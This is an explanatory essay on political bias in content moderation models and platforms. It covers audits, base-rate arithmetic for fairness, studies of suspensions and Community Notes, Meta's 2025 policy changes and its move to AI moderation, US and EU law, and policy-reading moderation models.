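A common reply to audits such as Rozado's is that a moderation model doesn't have to protect Republicans the way it protects Jews or disabled people. People choose their parties, and voters need to be able to insult parties that seek power. A filter that treated "Republicans are corrupt" as strictly as "Jews are corrupt" would remove a lot of normal political speech.

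Rozado, by contrast, regards unequal treatment by an AI system as mostly contrary to liberal values, even when it is based on something people partly choose, such as their politics or religion. His case is stronger for threats and dehumanising language than for ordinary insults, because calling people animals isn't a criticism of their policies.

The two sides can disagree about this and still accept part of Rozado's result. A model may treat women and Republicans differently because a written policy protects one group and not the other. A difference between Democrats and Republicans can't be defended that way, because nearly any policy would protect both parties or neither. The gap between them should therefore be close to zero. Rozado noted that his political result didn't fit the pattern of his other results, in which the system mostly favoured groups that the left considers disadvantaged.

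A gap of zero would still be compatible with a policy that is far too strict or too lenient towards both parties.

### Fundraising links in ChatGPT

In March 2026, users found that ChatGPT warned that links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe, but gave no such warning for similar links to ActBlue, its Democratic equivalent. This was close to a same-sentence test in a live product. OpenAI called it a technical glitch, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry classifies the case as an actual harm, on the grounds that unfair warnings about one side's fundraising platform can disrupt politics and infringe people's right to participate fairly.

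The warning system exists to stop attackers from hiding a user's private data in a web address, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) had explained that January. It wasn't designed to judge content. Before ChatGPT opens a link automatically, the system checks whether an independent web crawler has already recorded that exact address. If it has, the link can open; otherwise, the user may see a warning headed "Check this link is safe". Even a page on a well-known site can trigger the warning if the crawler missed it.

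That makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. If the crawler had recorded the ActBlue addresses but not the WinRed ones, the system would have produced this result without any information about either party. The effect on a Republican campaign would have been the same, and testing the feature with links from both platforms could have caught the problem.

The pair of links is weaker evidence of political bias than a pair of sentences, though, because two sentences can be identical except for a party's name, while two websites also differ in how they build their addresses and how much of each a crawler has seen. A similar dispute arose in 2025, when the head of America's Federal Trade Commission demanded to know why Gmail was blocking Republican messages. Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025) reported that specialists who track spam attributed the difference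 to WinRed's methods of sending bulk email, which they considered much more like spam than ActBlue's.

An auditor would need many links from both ActBlue and WinRed, including some the crawler had recorded and some it had not, to tell whether the warning came from a partisan rule or a gap in the crawler's records. If unrecorded ActBlue links triggered the warning as often as unrecorded WinRed links, the party would not be the cause.

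## When one side is sanctioned more often

A moderation model can remove more posts from one side than from the other even if it makes mistakes at the same rate on both.

### Equal error rates, unequal removals

Suppose side A and side B each write 10,000 posts, and 2% of side A's posts and 8% of side B's break the platform's rules. The model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of posts that follow the rules, and these rates are the same for both sides.

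| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 200 | 800 |
| Violations flagged | 160 | 640 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 98 | 92 |
| All posts flagged | 258 | 732 |
| Flag rate | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| Precision | 62% | 87% |

Both sides can complain about the model. It flags side B's posts nearly three times as often as side A's, but 38% of side A's flagged posts were innocent, compared with 13% of side B's.

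No adjustment removes both complaints while keeping the error rates equal. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this conflict. If p is the share of posts that break the rule, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

When the base rate p differs between two groups, an imperfect model can't equalize precision, recall and false positive rate all at once. Chouldechova studied software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants did. A given risk score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending in either group, but among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high risk.

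To flag both sides at equal rates, a platform would need a different threshold for each. If it raised side B's threshold until the model flagged only 258 of its posts, the model would miss at least 542 of the 800 violations, even if every remaining flag were correct. If it lowered side A's threshold until the model flagged 732 posts, at least 532 of them would not be violations, because side A has only 200.

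*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) reports that members of Facebook's policy team under Joel Kaplan took fairness to mean that misinformation models should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that the team once blocked a medical misinformation model that had clearly reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The team wanted the discrepancy between conservatives and liberals fixed first, which the researcher said would have made the model pointless.

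Bakalar and colleagues, who also worked at Facebook, proposed a different kind of equality. If wrongful removals do equal harm on both sides, and missed violations do too, the model should remove posts from either side once they reach the same probability of breaking the rule. This usually conflicts with equal error rates. If the scores of innocent posts and of violations form two bell curves of equal width, a post that only just gets flagged in the example above has an 18% chance of breaking the rule if it comes from side A and 48% if it comes from side B. On this measure the model is stricter with side A, even though it flags side B more.

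The next table compares three ways of setting the thresholds, using the same bell curves.

| Rule for the thresholds | Flagged, A / B | Innocent posts flagged, A / B | Violations missed, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 258 / 732 | 98 / 92 | 40 / 160 |
| Remove at a 33% chance of violation | 190 / 829 | 47 / 150 | 57 / 121 |
| Equal flag rates, by relaxing side B's threshold | 258 / 258 | 98 / 1 | 40 / 543 |

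Using the same probability threshold for everyone widens the gap in removals to more than four to one. It also makes an innocent post from side B more than three times as likely to be flagged as one from side A. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found the same conflict in pretrial release decisions. Several definitions of fairness required a separate threshold for each race. A single threshold held everyone to one standard but could produce stark racial disparities.

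The kind of equality that matters may depend on what happens after a post is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. By that reasoning, a platform should worry more about wrongly flagged posts when its model deletes them automatically than when it sends them to human reviewers.

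A company can use borderline posts to check whether its model applies the same standard to both sides. For each group, Bakalar and colleagues estimate what share of the posts scoring close to the threshold actually break the rule. If 20% of one side's borderline posts are violations and 50% of the other's are, the model is stricter with the first side, whatever the total number of removals. Outsiders can rarely run this test because it requires the model's scores.

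### Suspensions after the 2020 election

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of Twitter, now X, that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They identified 100,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

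The researchers then examined which news sites each group had linked to in the month before the election. They had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 sites, 20 each from mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Critics might suspect the fact-checkers of leaning left, so the researchers also collected ratings from groups of laypeople balanced between the parties. Under both sets of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. It still shared far more of these links when only Republicans rated the sites, according to *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?* (Macpherson, 2025), a research review from the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

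A politically neutral rule against misinformation would therefore probably have led to more suspensions in the Trump group, so unequal suspensions alone don't prove bias. This doesn't prove that Twitter was unbiased, and Mosleh and his colleagues don't claim that it does. They also caution that their politically active users don't represent Americans in general, but they found similar links between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

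The close match between the two ratios, about 4 for links and 4.4 for suspensions, may be a coincidence. In the worked example, four times as many violations produced only 2.8 times as many flags, because the model made mistakes on both sides. Rules about repeat offenders widen the gap. If a platform suspended anyone with two flagged posts, two given posts from side B would be about eight times as likely to both be flagged as two from the other side (2.8 squared).

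It is also unclear which rules the suspended accounts had broken. Linking to an unreliable site isn't necessarily a violation, and Macpherson notes that the researchers estimated the conservative accounts were more likely to be bots. Hate speech is probably not the main explanation. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* followed tweets from one day in September 2022 and found that 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later. Hateful tweets were only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable tweets, whereas scams were 29 points more likely to. When a platform removes violations at nearly the same rate as other posts, breaking the rule more often causes a side to lose few additional posts. However, this audit covered a later period and did not divide users by party.

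An account's suspension doesn't show whether software or an employee made the decision. The election study is therefore evidence about Twitter's enforcement as a whole and can't establish how a moderation model behaved.

### Flags that need agreement from both camps

A later study did not rely on fact-checkers. On X, volunteers can write a Community Note explaining why a post is misleading. Other volunteers rate the note, and an algorithm publishes it only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed.

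Posts by Republicans received about 60% of the proposed notes and 70% of the 19,569 notes that the algorithm accepted, or 2.3 accepted notes for every one on a Democratic post. The imbalance was largest for health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the posts with accepted notes, and smallest for the economy, at 64%. A larger number of Republican users probably doesn't explain the imbalance, since Democrats were still the larger group in a random sample of posts.

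The gap widened under the requirement for cross-party agreement, which should have narrowed it if partisan volunteers had caused it by targeting Republicans. This is good evidence that the asymmetry is not just a perception of liberal fact-checkers. But 2.3 is not a ratio of violation rates, because nobody checked the posts without proposed notes. If volunteers looked harder for mistakes in Republican posts, they would have found more of them, and people in both camps might still have agreed with the notes. The acceptance rate also depends on how many poor notes people write. Volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts and only 13 were accepted, which may reflect the quality of his critics' notes more than the accuracy of his posts.

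Human volunteers make these judgments, and the algorithm combines their ratings but doesn't judge whether a post is true. A note leaves the post up. The result matters for Meta as well as X, because Meta has moved from professional fact-checkers to Community Notes. Renault and colleagues expect Republicans to receive more sanctions than Democrats whether platforms use fact-checkers or Community Notes.

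### Whose posts come down, and why

Groups other than conservatives also report losing more posts and accounts. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked 909 Americans whether a platform had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
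|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |
| Liberal | 30% | 13% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Very conservative | 34% | 14% |
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |

After the researchers accounted for other characteristics, the odds of losing content were 1.8 times as high for conservatives as for moderates, and 3.2 times as high for transgender people as for others. Black people did not lose content significantly more often than white people, but a larger share of them lost an account (16% versus 10%). The political gap in lost content is fairly small, particularly between conservatives and liberals. The question also excluded removals that people accepted as justified, so a group that disputes more of its removals would appear to lose more posts.

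Haimson and colleagues analysed written answers from 207 conservative, transgender or Black people who had lost content or an account. Conservatives more often described losing clear misinformation, posts about Covid-19, and nudity that broke the platform's rules. Transgender people more often described posts that platforms had removed as "adult" although they seemed to follow the rules, such as educational material about surgery. Black people more often described losing posts about racism or racial justice. The researchers concluded that platforms had mostly removed conservatives' posts for breaking the rules, while the posts the other two groups lost often followed the rules or fell into a grey area.

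If that is right, the groups have different complaints. Conservatives resemble side B in the worked example, with more violations, while transgender and Black users face a higher false positive rate. But the researchers never saw the posts and relied on what people said about them. Political posts, the ones most likely to produce a complaint of political bias, came up about equally often in all three groups (21% to 24%).

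The researchers' own norms also affected the classification. A transgender participant had posted "Men are trash" about a sexual assault. The researchers treated the post as a grey area because they considered criticism of a dominant group different from criticism of a marginalised one. A policy that protected men and women equally could count the post as a violation. Haimson and colleagues disclosed that they were all liberal and said they had tried to analyse the answers without regard to participants' politics.

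Most people thought the platform itself had removed their content, and about 23% blamed a volunteer moderator or administrator. These answers don't distinguish between removals by the platform's software and removals by its employees. The paper cites one finding about automation, from Facebook's own researchers in 2019, that Black users were 50% more likely than white users to have their accounts disabled under a proposed automated system for Instagram. Like the Twitter suspension figures, this finding only measures outcomes.

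A study that Macpherson describes gives more direct evidence about models. It tested five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, on real posts from a neighbourhood social network. The algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described experiencing racism, and so did human users. Describing racism isn't normally against the rules, so this is clearer evidence of wrongful flags than a difference in total removals would be.

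### Volunteer moderators on Reddit

On Reddit, volunteers moderate separate forums called subreddits, and their politics seem to affect what they remove. Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, interviewed Justin Huang about his research with Jangwon Choi and Yuqin Wan on more than a hundred local subreddits. Moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics, and Huang said this bias existed on both sides.

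The study covered more than 600 million comments, according to Dataconomy (2024). On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62. That small difference could hide a lot of bias within individual forums. If left-wing moderators removed too many conservative comments in some subreddits and right-wing moderators removed too many liberal ones in others, the site-wide totals might be nearly equal.

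Experiments suggest that commitment to a cause strengthens this behaviour. Nautilus reports a study in which people whose identity was closely tied to a political cause removed almost 30% of the comments they disagreed with and about 16% of those they found more agreeable.

Counts of sanctions on real forums are harder to interpret because people who argue where most others disagree with them may also be ruder. Shen, Yoder and colleagues (2020) developed a measure of moderator bias that accounts for each user's posting behaviour. They used it to test whether some users of a political debate group on Ravelry, a website for knitters, were right to believe the moderators were biased.

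All of this research concerns human decisions. It could still matter for a moderation model trained on past removals, because the model might learn to treat disagreement with the moderators as a sign that a comment breaks the rules.

### If one side wrote the rule

A conservative could accept the arithmetic and still object that the violation rates aren't neutral, because someone decided what counts as a violation. Suppose that six percentage points of side B's 8% violation rate come from a kind of post that only side A wants to ban. Without that ban, each side would have a violation rate of 2% and a flag rate of 2.6%. The model's recall and false positive rate would be the same with or without the ban, so an audit of the model's errors could not reveal that the ban caused the gap.

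An audit can miss biased labels in the same way. Bakalar and colleagues warn that many fairness measures assume the labels are correct. Imagine that raters wrongly labelled 400 of side B's innocent posts as violations, so that side's true violation rate is 4%, and that the model flags 80% of those posts too. An audit using the raters' labels would still show a false positive rate of 1% for both sides. The true rate for side B would be 4.3%, because the model would have flagged 412 of that side's 9,600 innocent posts.

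Balanced juries are a good test of this second problem. The low-quality links and the Community Notes both showed an asymmetry when people from both parties took part in the rating, and the links showed it even when only Republicans' ratings were counted. Liberal raters therefore probably don't explain the whole gap. But these ratings don't show what the raters wanted removed. A Republican might rate a news site as untrustworthy and still want Twitter to allow links to it. In the headline experiment by Appel and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about removal even when they agreed that a headline was false.

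To test the rule itself, researchers could recount violations under alternative definitions, including one written by the side that loses more posts. If that side still broke the rules more often under its own definition, a rule biased against it could not explain the whole gap. If the gap disappeared, the choice of definition would explain it, and the two sides would have to argue about the policy. The trustworthiness ratings are only a partial version of this test, because different groups judged the news sites but the researchers chose the 60 sites and made reliability the standard.

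Requiring both camps to agree has a different limitation, because it leaves out the posts they disagree about most. A note calling the bathroom video's caption hateful would probably never get enough support from both sides to appear. Facebook would still have to decide whether to leave the video up.

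## How companies and governments set the standard

Meta judges cases like the bathroom video under the policy in force at the time, and it rewrote that policy on January 7, 2025. A moderation model that had enforced the old rules perfectly would have made mistakes under the new ones. Donald Trump was about to return to the presidency, and Zuckerberg had called Trump's election victory a "cultural tipping point", according to WYSU (2025), a public radio station.

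Politics had pushed the companies the other way four years earlier, when Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump after the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the suspensions strengthened Texas Republicans' belief that platforms were biased against conservatives, and that the state passed a law to stop the perceived bias.

### What Meta stopped forbidding

Meta's old rules prohibited users from calling women household objects or calling transgender people "it". CNN's *Calling women 'household objects' now permitted on Facebook* (2025) reported that Meta had deleted both examples with immediate effect. The new rules also permit "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation, on the grounds that these are subjects of political and religious debate. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) noted that Meta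 had also deleted every mention of the offline violence that hate speech might cause.

Meta's exception for mental illness now allows "Gay people are mentally ill" but not "Christians are mentally ill", because religion is a protected characteristic that the exception doesn't cover. A model that flagged only the second sentence in a same-sentence test would be applying Meta's policy correctly.

EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed Meta's promise to make fewer mistakes but objected that the company had loosened its rules selectively, particularly for anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Meta had argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say "on TV or the floor of Congress". If that were the whole standard, it is hard to see why the exception that lets users call people mentally ill would cover only gender and sexual orientation, since politicians insult many other groups.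 A religious conservative could reply that the old rule banned one side of an ongoing debate. That is a reason to change the rule, but both versions take a position on whom people may call mentally ill.

### What Meta stopped looking for

Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would also narrow the focus of its automated systems to "illegal and high-severity violations", such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, said he worried more about the changes to harmful content policies than about the end of fact-checking.

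This can matter more than rewording a rule. If the model checks only reported posts, then

overall recall = share of violations that users report × recall on reported posts

Suppose a model checks only the posts that users report. If users report 10% of bullying posts and the model catches 80% of those, it catches 8% of all bullying posts, even though neither the ban on bullying nor the model's accuracy has changed. Relying on reports also gives partisan users more influence over which posts get checked.

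Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 offers some evidence of what followed. The company said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half from the previous quarter. On Facebook, there were small increases in bullying and harassment, from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%, and in violent and graphic content, from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) had forecast that enforcement could stop in 97% of key policy areas, but this was an estimate of what the changes might permit, not a count of what Meta stopped doing.

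Meta's two results are both less informative than they look. A company makes fewer mistaken removals when it removes less content, even if its judgment doesn't improve. If 90% of removals are correct, 1,000 removals include 100 mistakes and 500 include 50.

The share of views that go to hateful posts also can't be compared directly before and after the rewrite, because the rewrite changed what counts as hateful. Suppose that 30 of every 100,000 views went to posts that broke the old rules, and that a third of those views went to posts the new rules permit. If views of both the permitted and the banned posts then rose by a fifth, 36 of every 100,000 views would go to posts that broke the old rules, but only 24 to posts that break the new ones. The official figure would fall from 0.030% to 0.024% even though users saw more of what Meta used to ban. Measuring the effect of the change would require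 people to label posts from before and after January 2025 under both policies.

### Who applies the rules now

In 2026 Meta changed who enforces its content rules more than it changed the rules themselves. Language models have already replaced half of its requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta wants them to handle nine out of ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company is also reducing its use of the outside firms that employ many of its reviewers. According to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*, Meta had no plans to change its community guidelines as part of this move.

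Meta describes the technology as a way to apply human judgment "more consistently across billions of pieces" of content, in a statement quoted in San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*. If that works, the company's policy will matter more, because thousands of reviewers soften a rule by each interpreting it slightly differently, whereas one model applies its own interpretation to everyone. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls the change promising but warns that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. The Board wants Meta to publish its assessments and submit to independent oversight during the transition.

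X's reliance on language models is harder to measure. The company prefers to answer objectionable posts with "counter-speech", according to policies quoted in NetChoice and CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). Since July 2025, X has let AI programs write Community Notes, but human raters still decide which notes appear. X has described its tools for finding posts that violate its policies as a mix of machine learning and simpler rules, so it is unclear what share of removals language models decide.

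### The Texas and Florida laws

Governments have tried to influence these choices, but few of their measures apply equally to moderation models and chatbots.

| Measure | Moderation model | Chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas H.B. 20 and Florida S.B. 7072 (2021) | Yes, on large platforms | No, the duties concern users' posts |
| FTC inquiry into "tech censorship" (2025) | Yes, but it only gathers information | Not its main subject |
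| Executive order on federal purchases (2025) | Only if an agency buys a language model for moderation | Yes, if the government buys the model |
| FTC proposal on AI accuracy (2026) | Perhaps, if a company sells one as objective | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | Yes | Mostly no, unless the answer appears on a platform |

Texas's H.B. 20 prohibits platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States from censoring people because of their viewpoint. "Censor" includes demonetising a post or showing it to fewer people. The law makes exceptions for some content, such as specific threats of violence against someone because of their race or religion. Florida's S.B. 7072 prohibits platforms from banning political candidates and requires them to apply their own standards consistently. NetChoice and CCIA, two technology trade groups, sued to overturn both laws.

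In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a feed like Facebook's as the company's own expression when the company uses its standards to decide what appears there. The Court said Texas could not interfere to correct a supposed imbalance, because it is "no job for government" to decide how much of each view private speakers should carry. It sent the Texas case and a similar Florida case back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not weighed the laws' unconstitutional uses against their legitimate ones.

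In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of five justices who fully supported the majority opinion, asked what would happen if a platform's owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and left the model to decide what that meant. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, lists this among the kinds of moderation that the First Amendment might not fully protect.

Meta's arrangement looks safer than her example because people write its Community Standards and the company trains models to apply them. A small platform that bought a moderation service and accepted the vendor's definition of hate would be closer to her example. The platform could reply that choosing the vendor was an editorial choice, but that argument is weaker if nobody at the platform can explain what the service removes.

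Florida later made a version of this argument, claiming that algorithms choose what users see without human involvement. Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida rejected it in his *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). He reasoned that people adopt the standards and build the algorithms that apply them, so the First Amendment covers feeds that mix human rules with AI. He left more room to regulate a platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them watching.

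Hinkle also thought the duty of consistency was probably too vague to enforce, because consistency "is often in the eye of the beholder" and the penalties are severe. But he refused to decide the case without a trial, because the facts about how widely the laws apply were still in dispute. He scheduled the trial for September (Atkins, 2026, *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*).

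States also face limits when they demand more moderation. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that Section 230 overrides a state requirement for platforms to monitor and filter content. That requirement came from H.B. 18, a separate law meant to protect minors.

### Ideological neutrality as federal policy

In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, began an inquiry into "tech censorship". It asked the public for examples of platforms banning people, demonetising them or quietly reducing their reach because of their speech or affiliations. This request for information did not impose a standard on any moderation model.

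Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing material such as a model's standing instructions. The order does not govern which posts platforms such as Facebook remove, and a company can avoid it by not selling to the government.

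The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed that July, would reach further because it covers AI products on the open market. The agency argues that people expect an AI system to aim for truthful answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the system towards ideological goals. Inside Privacy (2026) explains that the proposal distinguishes such steering from ordinary errors, and that a company can reduce its legal risk with a prominent disclosure. A company whose chatbot openly advertised a conservative or progressive outlook would therefore face less legal risk than one whose chatbot claimed to be objective.

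EFF (2026) and two allied groups want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that it would make the agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, which is itself a judgment about viewpoint. The objection is convincing for disputed subjects. To show that an answer about gender identity departed from the truth, the FTC would first have to decide what the truth was. But the agency might not always have to rule on a particular answer. If a company sold a product as impartial, internal instructions to favour one party could prove deception.

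By the same reasoning, a company that sold a moderation service as politically neutral and secretly made it stricter with Republicans might also be deceiving its customers. That extends the FTC's theory beyond its examples, which concern the answers people get from AI systems. (The Oversight Board's tests of July 2026 also concern what chatbots write, not what moderators remove.)

### Europe's duty to explain

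The European Union's Digital Services Act largely leaves platforms to choose their own rules for legal speech and regulates how they apply them. When a platform removes or demotes a post, Article 17 requires it to tell the user why. The explanation must identify the rule and the relevant facts, and disclose any use of automation to find the post or decide what to do with it.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to a platform about a moderation decision. The platform cannot decide these complaints by automated means alone, which limits how far Meta can automate appeals in Europe. Users can then go to an independent dispute body under Article 21, though its decisions aren't binding. Article 15 also requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate.

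A platform's explanation of a moderation decision can help a user with a political complaint decide whether to dispute the policy or its enforcement. If the cited rule has nothing to do with the post, for example, the model or a reviewer probably made a mistake. Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to respect freedom of expression when they enforce their terms, so a dispute body could consider whether a decision did so, as well as whether the platform got the facts right. But the Act has no general requirement to treat viewpoints equally.

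These provisions usually do not cover a chatbot's answers, because they concern content that users provide. The distinction is less clear when a chatbot posts on a social network. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X's use of its chatbot Grok, mainly over sexualised images. The investigation falls under the Act's separate duty for very large platforms to assess and reduce risks.

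American officials see some foreign rules on online content as censorship. In August 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned large technology companies that weakening Americans' free speech to comply with European or British rules could violate American law. A company that wants one global model may therefore have to give it different policies in different places.

### Editorial freedom or a duty of neutrality

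Supporters of editorial freedom compare a platform to a newspaper or a bookshop, because the company running it chooses from other people's speech and its choices express what kind of place it wants to run. They also question who would enforce neutrality, which in Texas is the job of an elected attorney general who belongs to a political party. According to Hinkle, Florida's legislators had made it fairly clear that they wanted to curb a supposed liberal bias, and a future legislature could use the same power against conservative platforms.

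The opposing view compares large platforms to telephone companies, which must carry calls whatever the callers say. Texas has argued that platforms are common carriers too. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's H.B. 20. According to Media Coalition's summary, Judge Andrew Oldham's opinion treated content moderation as censorship rather than an editor's prerogative. The Supreme Court later vacated that decision, but the concern behind it remains. A few companies control much of the space for public argument, and a person who leaves Facebook can't take their audience along. Platforms also publish most posts without any employee reading them, and Section 230 generally shields them from liability as publishers.

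Unlike platforms, telephone companies don't rank calls or promise customers freedom from abuse, so the comparison between them fails in one important respect. Section 230 also protects platforms when they remove material in good faith, so a platform that relies on it isn't admitting that it must carry everything. Market power is a stronger argument for neutrality, but it supports making it easier to leave a platform, for example by letting people move their contacts to a rival service, at least as well as it supports government supervision of removals.

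*Moody* didn't settle every version of this dispute. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that some regulation of moderation could survive if the government had a better reason than balancing the debate. Huddleston (2026) points out that the justices disagreed about whether algorithms are a platform's expression. The legislators' evidence of bias is weaker than it seemed, since platforms can sanction one political group more often because its members break the rules more often.

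### Making "viewpoint neutral" precise enough for a classifier

H.B. 20 defines "censor" and "expression" but not "viewpoint". An engineer who had to make a model comply would need a definition that a computer can test. The obvious candidate is to pair each post with one that takes the other side but is otherwise the same, then require the model to make the same decision on both.

If b is the number of pairs in which the model flags only the post, and c is the number in which it flags only the mirror image, then over n pairs

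gap = (b − c)/n, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(b + c)/n

Suppose a company tests 4,000 pairs of equivalent posts, one from the left and one from the right. The model flags only the left-wing post in 180 pairs and only the right-wing post in 220. It therefore flags right-wing posts more often by one percentage point, with a margin of error just under one point, so the difference is barely statistically significant by the usual standard. Any large platform could afford this test, but it is hard to decide which left-wing and right-wing posts are equivalent.

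| Post | Possible mirror image | Result under a typical rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Republicans are idiots" | "Democrats are idiots" | A rule against insults treats both alike |
| "Republicans are idiots" | "Republicans are brilliant" | The same rule removes only the insult |
| "The Holocaust never happened" | "The Holocaust happened" | A rule against denial removes only the first |
| A caption calling a transgender woman male | A caption calling her a woman | Mastodon's rule removes only the first |

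The first two rows use the same post and the same rule but give opposite results. Swapping the target tests whether both parties get equal protection, while swapping the attitude tests whether people may criticise as freely as they praise. The Supreme Court used "viewpoint" in the second sense in *Matal v. Tam* (2017), when it struck down a ban on registering trademarks that disparage people. The government had argued that the ban was neutral because it protected every group equally, but Justice Samuel Alito answered that "giving offense is a viewpoint".

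That case limited the government, and courts need not read H.B. 20 the same way. If one did, a filter could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still break the law by removing insults. Under the narrower definition, the law would permit rules on tone but still prohibit platforms from banning Holocaust denial, which most respondents in the survey by Kozyreva and colleagues would have removed.

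Requiring consistency doesn't avoid the problem. Hinkle remarked that it would be hard to call any decision inconsistent if "a programmed-in-advance algorithm" made it, and a fixed classifier does always give the same text the same score. But it may flag one insult and miss a paraphrase of it, which most users would call inconsistent. To test for consistency, somebody has to decide which posts are alike, and the mirror images require the same decision.

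Judges more readily accept a law that can be applied without anyone reading the posts. In October 2026 a federal appeals court let Florida enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under 14, finding that the law was probably content-neutral, according to White's Associated Press report *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026). The court observed that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected", as MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) reports. A moderation model can't be content-neutral in this sense because its purpose is to judge content.

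A legislature could still write a narrow duty that works, such as requiring the same verdict when only the names of the two main parties change. The public could check compliance, and a platform would find it hard to defend a failure. Under a broader duty, a platform could handle the bathroom video in two ways. It could allow both the caption that calls the woman male and one that calls her a woman, or it could ban captions about anyone's gender, which would be neutral but would stop both sides from making their case. Mastodon.social could keep its misgendering rule in either case, because the Texas law's threshold is 50 million American users and it has far fewer.

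## Giving the model a written policy

If Mastodon.social wanted to automate its rule against misgendering, it would need a moderation model that applied that rule and not the developer's. With a trained classifier, the people who run the server would have to label thousands of posts, train the model on them, and repeat the work whenever the rule changed. A policy-reading model takes the rule as text, so they could write it themselves.

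The difference is easiest to see if the two models are written as functions:

- trained classifier: f(post) → score
- policy-reading model: g(policy, post) → verdict and reasons

The first function, f, doesn't take a policy as input, because the classifier has to infer the rules from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". Changing its norms means changing f, while a policy-reading model, g, needs only a different policy as input. But a developer still trained g, and that training affects how the model interprets the policy and what it does where the policy is vague.

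### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a research preview. Anyone can download, modify and use it. The user supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning before it classifies the text. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating.

The model is based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. OpenAI trained that tool by giving it policies and content to label, and rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts. This teaches a model to apply many policies, but it also makes the experts' reading of a policy the standard for applying it well.

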